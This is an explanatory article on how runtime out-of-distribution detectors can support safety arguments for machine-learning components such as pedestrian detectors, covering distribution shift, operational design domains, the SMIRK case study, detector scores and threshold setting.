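# Runtime out-of-distribution detection as evidence that validation conditions still hold

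## What does a safety argument assume when it relies on a test result?

An assurance argument, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety engineers have written them for decades, and some countries require them by law in critical industries, such as nuclear energy in Britain (Dong, Huang and colleagues, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, 2021). In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless cars, which take a safety-case approach, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring its performance after release (UN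 News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

Machine-learning components don't fit this tradition well. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that nobody can find and correct the line of code that made a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. Some errors will always remain, so engineers argue statistically, measuring an error rate on test data and claiming that the rest of the system can tolerate it.

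### From the test set to the road

Suppose a car has a pedestrian detector, a neural network that classifies each camera image by whether there is a person in the car's path. Its developers assemble a test set of images not used in training, 10% of them from night drives. People label every image with the correct answer, and the developers count how often the network's output differs from the label. In this invented example, the network is wrong on 2% of the day images and 12% of the night images, so the measured error rate is e = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%.

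The safety case now has to justify the step from "the error rate on the test set is 3%" to "the error rate in operation is 3%". Part of that step is ordinary sampling statistics. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, calculate this part for a stop-sign detector that may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs. To show with 99.99% confidence that the detector meets this limit, they need it to overlook fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 test images of stop signs.

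That calculation accounts only for chance in which test images were drawn. The safety argument also relies on conditions that a larger test set does not help to meet. Kläs and colleagues state that the test images must be a representative sample of the roads where the car will drive, their labels must be correct, people must use the component only as intended, and the context must not change.

The validation conditions are the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers from which the test data came. The stationarity assumption is that inputs and correct answers in operation follow the same joint distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often make this assumption without comment, under the name of "independent and identically distributed" data or the "closed-world assumption".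 It is also easy to overlook in a real argument. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, build an example in which a network has to find traffic cones at roadworks. The evidence for its performance is that it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%) in testing. Herd and Heinemann add some uncertainty because the quality of the dataset may be in doubt, and warn that a later shift in the data can invalidate the whole argument.

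### The error rate as an average

A trained network that has stopped learning gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, stresses this, and it means that the "probability" in an error probability does not come from the network at all. It comes from which inputs turn up, and with which correct answers. Written out, the expected error is

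e = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of an image x and a correct answer y, f(x) is the network's answer, L is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x, y) is how often the pair occurs. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.) The test result is an estimate of e from a finite sample. Since f stays the same after release, any change in e has to come through P.

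The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Each split gives its own way of grouping the same average:

e = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

e = Σ_y P(y) · P(f(X) ≠ y | y)

So there are four quantities through which the error rate can move, and the pedestrian detector can illustrate each.

- **P(X), the frequency of inputs.** Winter comes and the share of night images rises from 10% to 40%. The network is exactly as good by day and as bad by night as it was before, but the error rate is now 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%, double the figure in the safety case.
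- **P(Y), the frequency of answers.** Suppose 20% of the test images contain a pedestrian, and the network overlooks 7% of those and wrongly reports a person in 2% of the rest. That again makes 3%. On a route past schools, where half the images contain a pedestrian, it makes 4.5%.
- **P(X|Y), the appearance of each class.** Pedestrians put on dark rain capes, and the network now overlooks 17% of them. With pedestrians still in 20% of images, the error rate is 5%.
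- **P(Y|X), the correct answer to a given input.** The manufacturer decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians from now on. If 2% of all images show a scooter rider and nobody else, and the network has been answering "no pedestrian" to every one of them, then 2% of its answers turn from right to wrong overnight. The images have not changed.

Pai, like Dong and colleagues, uses a shorter formula, which sums over inputs alone and weights each misclassified input by its probability in use. Software engineers call that set of weights the operational profile. The shorter formula works as long as each input has one correct answer that doesn't change. It becomes risky in the scooter case because the weights stay the same while the list of misclassified inputs grows.

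Stationarity is a stronger premise than the conclusion needs. If the share of night images fell to 5%, the error rate would drop from 3% to 2.5%, and the conclusion would still hold. But an engineer can only call a change harmless after finding out how the error rate differs between conditions, which can't be worked out from the single 3% figure.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The literature has names for the changes that come up most often. Each name specifies what changes and also what stays fixed.

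In a **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation P(Y|X) of correct answers to inputs stays fixed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. More of the images are dark, but the correct label for a person is still "person".

In a **label shift**, the class frequencies P(Y) change while the appearance of each class P(X|Y) stays fixed. The usual example is medical diagnosis, where diseases become more or less common over time but keep causing the same symptoms, as the online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning explains. Usage varies a little, and Hodge and colleagues depict label shift as the arrival of a new class, a more drastic change than one in the frequencies of known classes.

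In a **concept shift**, the relation P(Y|X) changes. The textbook's example is the American word for a soft drink, which varies by region, so the same can has a different correct name a few states away. Job titles and criteria for mental illness also change over time. Some definitions also require P(X) to stay the same, including the one in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which is about software that models what students know.

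The categories can overlap even when only one thing changes. Suppose a blurred dark shape at the roadside appears equally often in images with a pedestrian and in images without one. The shape is then no evidence either way, so the probability that a pedestrian is present is the base rate, which is 20% in the test set. On the school route the base rate is 50%, so the correct probability for the same shape changes too, even though the only change was a label shift. This does not happen with an image sharp enough to make the correct answer certain. If every image were that sharp, the school route would meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

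*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a broader class that contains both covariate shift and label shift. Write P for the old distribution and Q for the new one. The shift is "factorizable" if the ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y) equals h(x) · g(y), where h depends only on the input and g only on the answer. It is covariate shift when g is constant and label shift when h is constant. Any factorizable shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. A real winter is probably closer to this than to either pure case, since it brings both more darkness and fewer people on foot. The pure categories are best read as assumptions people make so that they can calculate something, and researchers have criticised both as too narrow for common tasks.

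### The operational design domain

Safety cases for vehicles already describe the intended conditions, but that description does not settle what they assume when they rely on a test result. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of declared conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. The standard definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adopts from the vehicle engineers' body SAE, expressly includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might be public roads in one city at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow.

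A car that drives at night 10% of the time satisfies that description, and so does one that drives at night 40% of the time and has twice the error rate. The ODD specifies which conditions may occur but not how often each occurs, and the expected error is an average that depends on those frequencies.

Wiesbrock gives a toy example in which a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%; another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both test sets fall within "pictures of cats and dogs in Germany", but the correct figure for Germany is 90.7%, because the actual ratio is three dogs to four cats. Pai accordingly treats a careful description of the input probabilities as a key requirement when defining the ODD, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also calls for probabilities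 within the ODD, since a list of scenarios is not enough.

Real detectors vary in the same way. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained an object detector on a large set of American driving images and counted how many of the labelled people it found. It found 65% both overall and in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure is weak evidence because it rests on so few cases, but the rainy-night figure comes from 375 people. To address this variation, they divide the ODD into situations, estimate a failure rate for each, and weight the rates by how often each situation occurs. This accounts for changes in the mix of situations, provided somebody keeps the weights up to date. It still assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, which is a narrower and more plausible stationarity assumption.

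Leaving the ODD is a different problem, and in one respect easier to quantify. Kläs and colleagues conservatively assume that the component fails on every input from outside the ODD. If a share q of inputs comes from outside, the failure probability is at most p(1 − q) + q, where p is the bound from testing. With q = 0.05%, the stop-sign detector needs a p of about 0.15% to meet its target of 0.2%. This p still bounds only an average over inputs inside the ODD, weighted by their proportions in the test set.

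### An unfamiliar input and a changed distribution

Two things can now go wrong for the pedestrian detector, and either can happen without the other. A single image may be unlike anything in the training data. Across the whole stream, images and their correct answers may no longer occur together as often as they did in validation.

A person in carnival costume carrying a mattress across the road might appear in one image in 100,000, both now and when the developers collected their data. A test set of 10,000 images will probably contain no such example. When the car encounters one, the input is novel even though the distribution has not changed. Hodge and colleagues make the related point that an input can lie inside the ODD and still be out of distribution for the model, as with a rare traffic sign that appeared in very few training images.

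In the winter case, by contrast, every night image resembles night images from the test set, so inspecting a single image cannot reveal that there are now four times as many. The change is visible only across many images. Out of 1,000 independent draws from the validation conditions, the number of night images would almost always lie between 70 and 130, so a count of 400 is overwhelming evidence of a change. In the scooter case, counting images would not help either, because the change is in the correct answers.

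An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside the model, scores how much each input differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A basic detector handles one input at a time and has no access to correct answers. But safety engineers also cite the absence of alarms as evidence for the stationarity assumption, which is a claim about the whole stream of inputs and answers.

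## What is a runtime detector supposed to prove in the argument?

A safety argument can use a detector as a filter or as evidence. As a filter, the detector rejects unfamiliar inputs, a fallback handles them, and engineers limit the safety claim to accepted inputs. When the detector is used as evidence, engineers conclude that the validation conditions still hold because it has raised no alarms for weeks or months. It doesn't need to reject any inputs for this purpose. The two uses are easy to confuse because one detector can serve both at once.

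### What a filter leaves open

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats a monitor as a filter that aims to detect and reject a model's incorrect predictions. Its example is a network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft, and it sorts monitors for this network into three types. An ODD monitor checks that the aircraft is operating in the declared conditions. An OOD monitor rejects images that differ from the training data, even when the aircraft is within those conditions. An "out-of-model-scope" monitor uses the network's internal states or outputs to identify images that this network will probably get wrong.

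All three types look for what Dario and colleagues call data threats, meaning individual points in the input space that could cause a failure. A change in how often familiar images occur is not such a point, so no type in the scheme covers it directly.

The arithmetic shows why this matters. Write A for the set of inputs that the filter accepts. The restated claim concerns the error rate within A:

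e_A = P(f(X) ≠ Y | X ∈ A)

The expected loss on accepted inputs is the sum of P(x, y) · L(f(x), y) over those inputs, divided by P(X ∈ A), the share of inputs that the filter accepts. It is still an average weighted by P.

Suppose the pedestrian detector gets a filter that accepts every day image and four out of five night images. It turns away the murkiest fifth, and the network's error rate on accepted night images is 8%, down from 12% on all of them. With 10% night images, as in the test set, the error rate on accepted inputs is

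(0.9 × 2% + 0.08 × 8%) / 0.98 ≈ 2.5%

In winter, with 40% night images, it is

(0.6 × 2% + 0.32 × 8%) / 0.92 ≈ 4.1%

The filter is working as designed, but the error rate is nearly two-thirds higher than the restated claim allows. The share of rejected images has also risen from 2% to 8%, so the fallback is needed four times as often. In the scooter case the filter doesn't help, because it accepts the same images as before, including those whose correct answer has changed.

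Engineers could make the more cautious claim that the error rate on accepted inputs is at most 8%, which holds for any mix of day and night. But this is more than three times the original figure, and it still assumes that the network will do no worse on future night images than on those in the test set. A filter limits the stationarity assumption to accepted inputs but does not remove it.

### The SMIRK emergency brake

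SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case, along with the code and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites that paper as an example of how a runtime control can connect to a structured assurance argument. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and no more than one pedestrian.

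When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. The image goes on to the out-of-distribution detector only if the network finds one. The detector is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It tends to rebuild images badly when they are unlike those it was trained on, so the mean squared difference between the original and the copy serves as a novelty score. If the score exceeds 0.004, the car does not brake. Otherwise, the system applies a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and then the car brakes with full force.

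So the autoencoder can only block braking. Borg and colleagues wanted it to protect against "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that isn't a person. They reasoned that a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian by braking but cannot counteract a ghost stop. On that reasoning, the acceptable response to an unfamiliar object is to leave the decision to the driver.

They set the threshold using images held back from training, including some of cylinders as known outliers. They chose roughly the value at which the detector rejected as many images as there were outliers. The scores of cylinders and people overlapped at close range, so they switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away.

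The out-of-distribution objects were five plain shapes from the simulator's catalogue. The cylinder was used in development, the sphere and cone in internal testing, and the cube and pyramid in the final verification, which a separate team led. Each shape crossed the road in 20 scenarios, while each of the eight human figures appeared in 616.

In both rounds of testing, the network alone produced too many false positives. These were images in which it reported a pedestrian where there was none, or placed the box around a real one too inaccurately. The autoencoder brought them under the limit:

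| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image within 80 m, internal test | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
| False positives per image within 80 m, verification | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, internal test | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, verification | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The autoencoder rejected every shape. The remaining false positives were detections of real people with inaccurate bounding boxes, and braking for them would have been right. The car also never braked for a shape in the simulated drives.

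The last row shows the drawback of adding the detector. During verification, the autoencoder rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a person. Of these, 2,546 showed the only adult man in that dataset, a construction worker. The development data had contained two men and a woman, none of them dressed for construction work. The detector had learned from only these three figures and sometimes classified a new one as an anomaly. The total miss rate of 3.2% still met the requirement, but it was almost eighteen times the network's own.

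Borg and colleagues cite the detector to support the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data. The tests support this claim for plain shapes on an empty road. But they included nothing that looks like a person without being one, such as a scarecrow or a shop-window dummy, so they don't measure the detector's miss rate for near-distribution inputs. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of such negative examples.

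The detector also appears under a much broader claim, that the component will keep satisfying both of its safety requirements in operation. One of those requirements is to recognise pedestrians. If fog caused the network to miss pedestrians, the car would fail to brake. The autoencoder would raise no alarm, because it checks an image only when the network detects a pedestrian. The alarm log would therefore look the same as on a clear day with no pedestrians.

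An earlier design might have done better on this point. The team first fed the whole camera image into the autoencoder, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But a cube in the road changed the whole-image score too little, so they switched to a crop around the detected object. This made the autoencoder a better filter but very probably a worse source of evidence about conditions. That hardly matters in the simulator, where nothing changes unless it is scripted. On a real road, the system would need another monitor for the surroundings.

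### Detectors in the York review

SMIRK's safety case follows a method from the University of York for arguing that machine-learning components are safe. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, reviewed what detectors can contribute at each stage of a system's life.

At the specification stage, engineers are meant to set a measurable target for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" sets no such target. When developers assemble the data, detectors can help them argue that it covers the ODD and contains no irrelevant or wrongly labelled examples. During training and verification, detectors show where the model has learned poorly, and the results can count towards the decision to release it.

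Hodge and colleagues say that, after release, detectors should identify anomalies in single inputs, shifts in the data as a whole, and novel scenarios that may call for a new ODD. They stress that changes come at different speeds. The lights in a warehouse can fail in an instant, while the plants around a farm robot grow over weeks. An anomalous input can trigger a fallback or a call to a human operator, but a shift in the data will probably require retraining the model, revising the ODD and the safety case, and going back to the specification stage.

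They add that runtime monitoring includes checking that the safety argument is still valid, which is the evidence use in other words. (Their own term "filter" refers to a detector built into the model, whatever engineers then do with its alarms.)

The review warns that some researchers treat "in distribution" as "safe" and judge a system's safety by its detector's accuracy. An unfamiliar input can be harmless, even though the safety case offers no guarantee for it. For example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should cope well under a black one, and an ideal detector would ignore the difference.

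Hodge and colleagues also argue that in a safety-critical application, missing few out-of-distribution inputs matters more than a high AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution input as more novel than a random in-distribution one. It doesn't measure how many out-of-distribution inputs the detector misses at the threshold in use. They still consider false alarms a problem, because too many slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

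Out-of-distribution inputs close to the training data remain much harder to detect than distant ones, and a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which out-of-distribution samples its evaluators choose. For SMIRK, a perfect score on cubes and pyramids is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector handles objects shaped like people.

### A confidence for every assumption

Herd and colleagues note that most runtime monitors report only whether something has violated a constraint and give no quantified confidence in a failure probability. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Engineers list the assumptions behind a guarantee established at design time, build a monitor for each to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and combine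 the estimates into a single figure.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. Formal verification, an exhaustive mathematical analysis of a model of the vehicle, shows that it will neither hit an obstacle nor lose the pipeline. The proof relies on six assumptions:

- **A1:** the vehicle's true current state is one of the starting states that the proof covers.
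- **A2:** it moves as the model of its dynamics predicts.
- **A3:** the obstacle detector's error in measuring distance stays within a bound.
- **A4:** the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline stay within bounds.
- **A5:** the obstacle detector overlooks no obstacle.
- **A6:** it reports no obstacle that isn't there.

They don't all matter at the same time. When the detector has reported an obstacle, overlooking one is not the current worry, so A5 drops out. When it has reported none, A3 and A6 drop out. The guarantee therefore holds if

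(no obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A4 and A5 hold) or (obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 hold)

(The published formula has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it.)

The probability of this condition is a lower bound on the probability of safety. Write H for "all the assumptions that currently matter hold". The proof makes safety certain when H is true, and the vehicle may also come through unharmed when H is false, so

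P(safe) = P(H) + P(not H) · P(safe | not H) ≥ P(H)

The hard part is calculating P(H), because the assumptions often fail together and multiplying their separate confidences is correct only if they fail independently. For example, murky water can blur a sonar image enough that the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, misses a real one or gets the distance wrong. Suppose five assumptions matter and each has a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 77% if they are independent, 95% if they only fail together, and 75% if no two fail at once.

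In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) require each monitor to be calibrated, so that, for example, the assumption should hold on 90% of the occasions when the monitor reports 90% confidence. They measure overconfidence separately, as the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeds the true frequency, because missed alarms, unlike false ones, are dangerous. They prove bounds on the calibration error when confidences are combined by multiplication or weighted averaging, and for multiplication they also bound the overconfidence.

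The method was tested on an underwater vehicle and on a car that has to climb a hill, both controlled by neural networks. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and successfully predicted safety violations. But the link to safety depends on two conditions that an engineer would have to establish separately. The model behind the proof has to account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, and a failed assumption has to be likely to lead to a real failure. An assumption that is too strict, such as no sensor noise, would keep the alarm on constantly.

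*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies a related idea to automated valet parking. A hazard analysis first identifies conditions, such as fog, darkness and speed, that can contribute to a collision. A Bayesian network, a model of how variables influence each other's probabilities, then combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the object detector. As the car measures its surroundings, the network updates the confidence in the safety claim and gives a variance for it.

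In principle, stationarity could be one more assumption on the list, monitored by an out-of-distribution detector, but the detector would be hard to calibrate. To learn what a given alarm score means, engineers need a record of cases where the assumption held and cases where it failed, in realistic proportions. They can test an underwater vehicle in murky water, but nobody has a representative sample of the ways next year's roads will differ from the test set. Ruchkin and colleagues also remark that it is unclear how far a single alarm, such as one for an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign, invalidates a guarantee against collisions.

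### How much silence is worth

Without a calibrated confidence, an engineer can still use Bayes' rule to work out what silence is worth. Let π be the probability, before looking at the monitor, that conditions have changed. Let α be the false alarm rate, here the probability of at least one alarm in an unchanged period of, say, a month. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that a real change raises no alarm in that time. After a silent month,

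P(changed | silence) = π · m / (π · m + (1 − π) · (1 − α))

The numerator is the probability that conditions changed and the monitor missed it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that conditions did not change and the monitor raised no false alarm.

Take a 10% prior probability of change and a 5% false alarm rate. If the monitor catches 60% of changes, m is 40%, and silence lowers the probability of change to

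0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

If it catches only 10% of changes, the result is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

In the second case, the engineer learns almost nothing from a month without alarms. For silence to lower the probability of a change to 1%, the monitor would have to catch about 91% of changes. A monitor that catches 5% sounds no more often after a change than before it, so its silence leaves the probability at exactly 10%. If a change makes alarms rarer, as fog could in SMIRK by depriving the autoencoder of images, silence is evidence that a change has happened. If a change stopped alarms entirely, silence would raise the probability to 10.5%.

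The false alarm rate has little effect. For the monitor that catches 60% of changes, a false alarm rate of 1% would give 4.3% and a rate of 20% would give 5.3%. Unfortunately, the false alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate, because it requires only ordinary data, while the miss rate requires examples of the changes themselves.

Both rates refer to a whole month, so per-image rates can't be used directly in their place. A detector that wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images will produce about 50 alarms per 1,000 images on a normal day, so complete silence will never occur. Engineers would have to define "silence" as an alarm count below some limit, and then find out how often a real change pushes the count above that limit.

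The miss rate also depends on what has changed. For example, the 10% prior might be split equally between two kinds of change. One is a kind of weather absent from the training data, which the monitor catches 95% of the time. The other is a new rule like the one about scooters, which doesn't change the images, so the monitor sounds in 5% of months, as it would without the rule. On average, this monitor catches 50% of changes. After a silent month, the probability of the new weather falls from 5% to 0.3%, while the probability of the new rule rises slightly, to 5.2%. Further silent months cannot distinguish the new rule from no change, because silence is equally likely in both cases.

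A monitor can therefore have a good average catch rate and still be useless against the change that would do the damage. The safety argument requires the miss rate under changes that would push the error rate beyond what the rest of the system can tolerate. SMIRK's tests on five plain shapes were not designed to measure that miss rate.

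## How do detectors score a single input?

Detectors differ mainly in their scoring function, which reduces an input to a single number that the detector compares with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe detectors for image classifiers in general as a scoring function plus a threshold in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors.

Take one camera image on its way through the pedestrian detector. It enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer but one produces the features, a list of often several hundred numbers that describe the image in whatever terms helped to tell the training classes apart. The final layer turns the features into one class score (or "logit") per class, here one for "pedestrian" and one for "no pedestrian". The softmax function then converts the class scores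 into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(a_c) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

where a_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. If "pedestrian" scores 10 and "no pedestrian" scores 2, the probability of a pedestrian comes out at 99.97%.

A detector can use the outputs, the features, or a separate model of what images normally look like. In the formulas below, S(x) is a novelty score, so a higher value means a more unusual image. (Many papers use the opposite sign.)

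### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest score uses the highest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this "maximum softmax probability" as a standard for later methods to beat:

S(x) = 1 − max_c p_c

Ideally, an unfamiliar image fits none of the known classes well, so the classifier spreads the probability over several of them. The probabilities can be badly wrong. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But its confidence in real digits was usually higher, so ranking the images by confidence separated most of the noise from the digits.

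Softmax throws away some information, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information by using the "energy" of the class scores. In its simplest form this is

S(x) = −log Σ_c exp(a_c)

The largest class score dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly the negative of that score. Suppose a second image scores 5 for "pedestrian" and −3 for "no pedestrian". The gap is 8, as for the first image, so the softmax confidence is again 99.97%. But the energy is about −10 for the first image and −5 for the second, so the second is rated more unusual. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a photo from the training classes and a photo of a house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.00 and 0.99, respectively, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

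They argue that energy follows how common an input is in the training data, because training lowers the energy of familiar images. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, since the loss depends only on the class probabilities. Adding the same amount to all of an image's class scores changes its energy without changing the loss. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) still use energy in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which scores how sharply the energy function curves around an image's features.

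### Scores from the features

Feature-based methods measure how far an image lies from the training images, using the network's own description of both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, first run all the training images through the network. For each class they average the features to get a mean μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix C for all classes together, which records how widely the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

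S(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the feature vector of the new image. The inverse of C puts distances into units of normal spread. Imagine two unrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if it occurs in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it occurs in the second.

The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features, which rejected the bell shape. Their own method makes no assumption about shape. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of the training images, and measure the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

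S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z is the scaled vector of the new image and z₍ₖ₎ is that of the neighbour. For a training set of 50,000 small photos they use k = 50. With a k that large, one freak training image cannot make a similar freak look normal. The price is that the training features have to stay in memory, although Sun and colleagues point out that modern search software can handle billions of them in milliseconds.

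### Models of the inputs

The remaining methods leave the classifier out and learn what normal images look like. SMIRK's autoencoder, which squeezes each image to about a thirtieth of its size, is one example. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use autoencoders to predict when a simulated self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road. As in SMIRK, the score is the mean squared error of the rebuilt image x′:

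S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where N is the number of pixel values. Training an autoencoder takes only images of ordinary driving, without labels, and the result works alongside any driving network. For the same reason, the score can't reflect which differences between images matter to that network.

A generative model goes further and assigns a probability density p(x) to every possible image. Developers train it to make the density of the training images as high as possible, and the novelty score is S(x) = −log p(x). One type, called a flow, transforms the image through reversible steps into a vector g(x) that should look like plain random noise. Its density follows exactly from

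log p(x) = log p₀(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

The first term is the log density of that vector under the noise distribution p₀, and the second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x.

A detector can score an image by its density, p(x), under a generative model of the training data, treating low density as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. This score can fail. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on photos of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to photos of house numbers than to the kinds of photos they were trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that density is the wrong quantity anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an image came from some other source depends on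 the ratio of its density under that source to p(x). To calculate this ratio, developers would also need a model of the unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues similarly argue that scores from a classifier don't measure what users care about.

| Score | What developers need in advance | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The trained classifier | Is the classifier unsure which known class to choose? |
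| Energy | The trained classifier | Are all the class scores low? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and a covariance matrix from labelled training images | Are the features far from every class mean, given the usual spread? |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of the training images | Do few training images have similar features? |
| Reconstruction error | An autoencoder trained on unlabelled images | Does compression damage this image more than a normal one? |
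| Generative likelihood | A density model trained on unlabelled images | Does the model assign this image a low density? |

For example, a mattress may hide all the features the pedestrian detector uses to recognise the person carrying it. The network could then assign a high probability to the road being clear, and the maximum softmax probability would not indicate that the scene is unusual.

### Setting the threshold

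To set the threshold, developers usually score in-distribution images held out of training and pick the value that 95% of the scores stay below. They avoid the training images because the networks have already adapted to them, which would make the threshold too strict for new images. Conveniently, this procedure needs no out-of-distribution images, but without them developers can set only the false alarm rate and must accept whatever miss rate results.

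The chosen false alarm rate is also an average over the validation conditions. Suppose the detector rejects 2% of familiar day images and 32% of familiar night images. With 10% night images, the false alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. In the winter case, with 40% night images, it rises to 14%. The false alarm rate on the detector's data sheet therefore depends on the same stationarity assumption that the detector is supposed to support.

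Even a 5% false-alarm rate produces frequent alarms when a detector scores many images. Borg and colleagues require SMIRK's pedestrian recognition to handle at least 10 images a second, which is 36,000 an hour. A detector that scored every image at that speed and accepted 95% of the familiar ones would raise 0.05 × 36,000 = 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. No driver would put up with that, and a fallback that slowed the car each time would make the car useless. SMIRK would raise far fewer false alarms because its autoencoder checks only some of the images.

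Suppose the car could tolerate one false alarm an hour. The detector could then flag only about 1 in 36,000 familiar images, so it would have to accept 99.997% of them. Developers can meet this requirement by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss every unfamiliar image whose score lies between the old threshold and the new one.

Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving, then use it to find the threshold for any false alarm rate they choose. On one of their datasets, the fitted curve has a mean error of 0.038 and gives a threshold of about 0.065 for a rate of 1% and about 0.092 for a rate of 1 in 36,000. The second threshold depends on the curve being accurate in a region with hardly any data. Confirming the 1 in 36,000 rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 108,000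 independent familiar images without a false alarm.

In their experiments, a stricter threshold reduced false alarms but made the detector miss more impending failures. They ran 72 simulated drives, most of them in rain, snow, fog or changing light, with three driving networks on three tracks. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 images, or about three seconds. The detector was supposed to raise an alarm in a window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. Their variational autoencoder caught 77% of these windows with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and 56% with it set for 1%.

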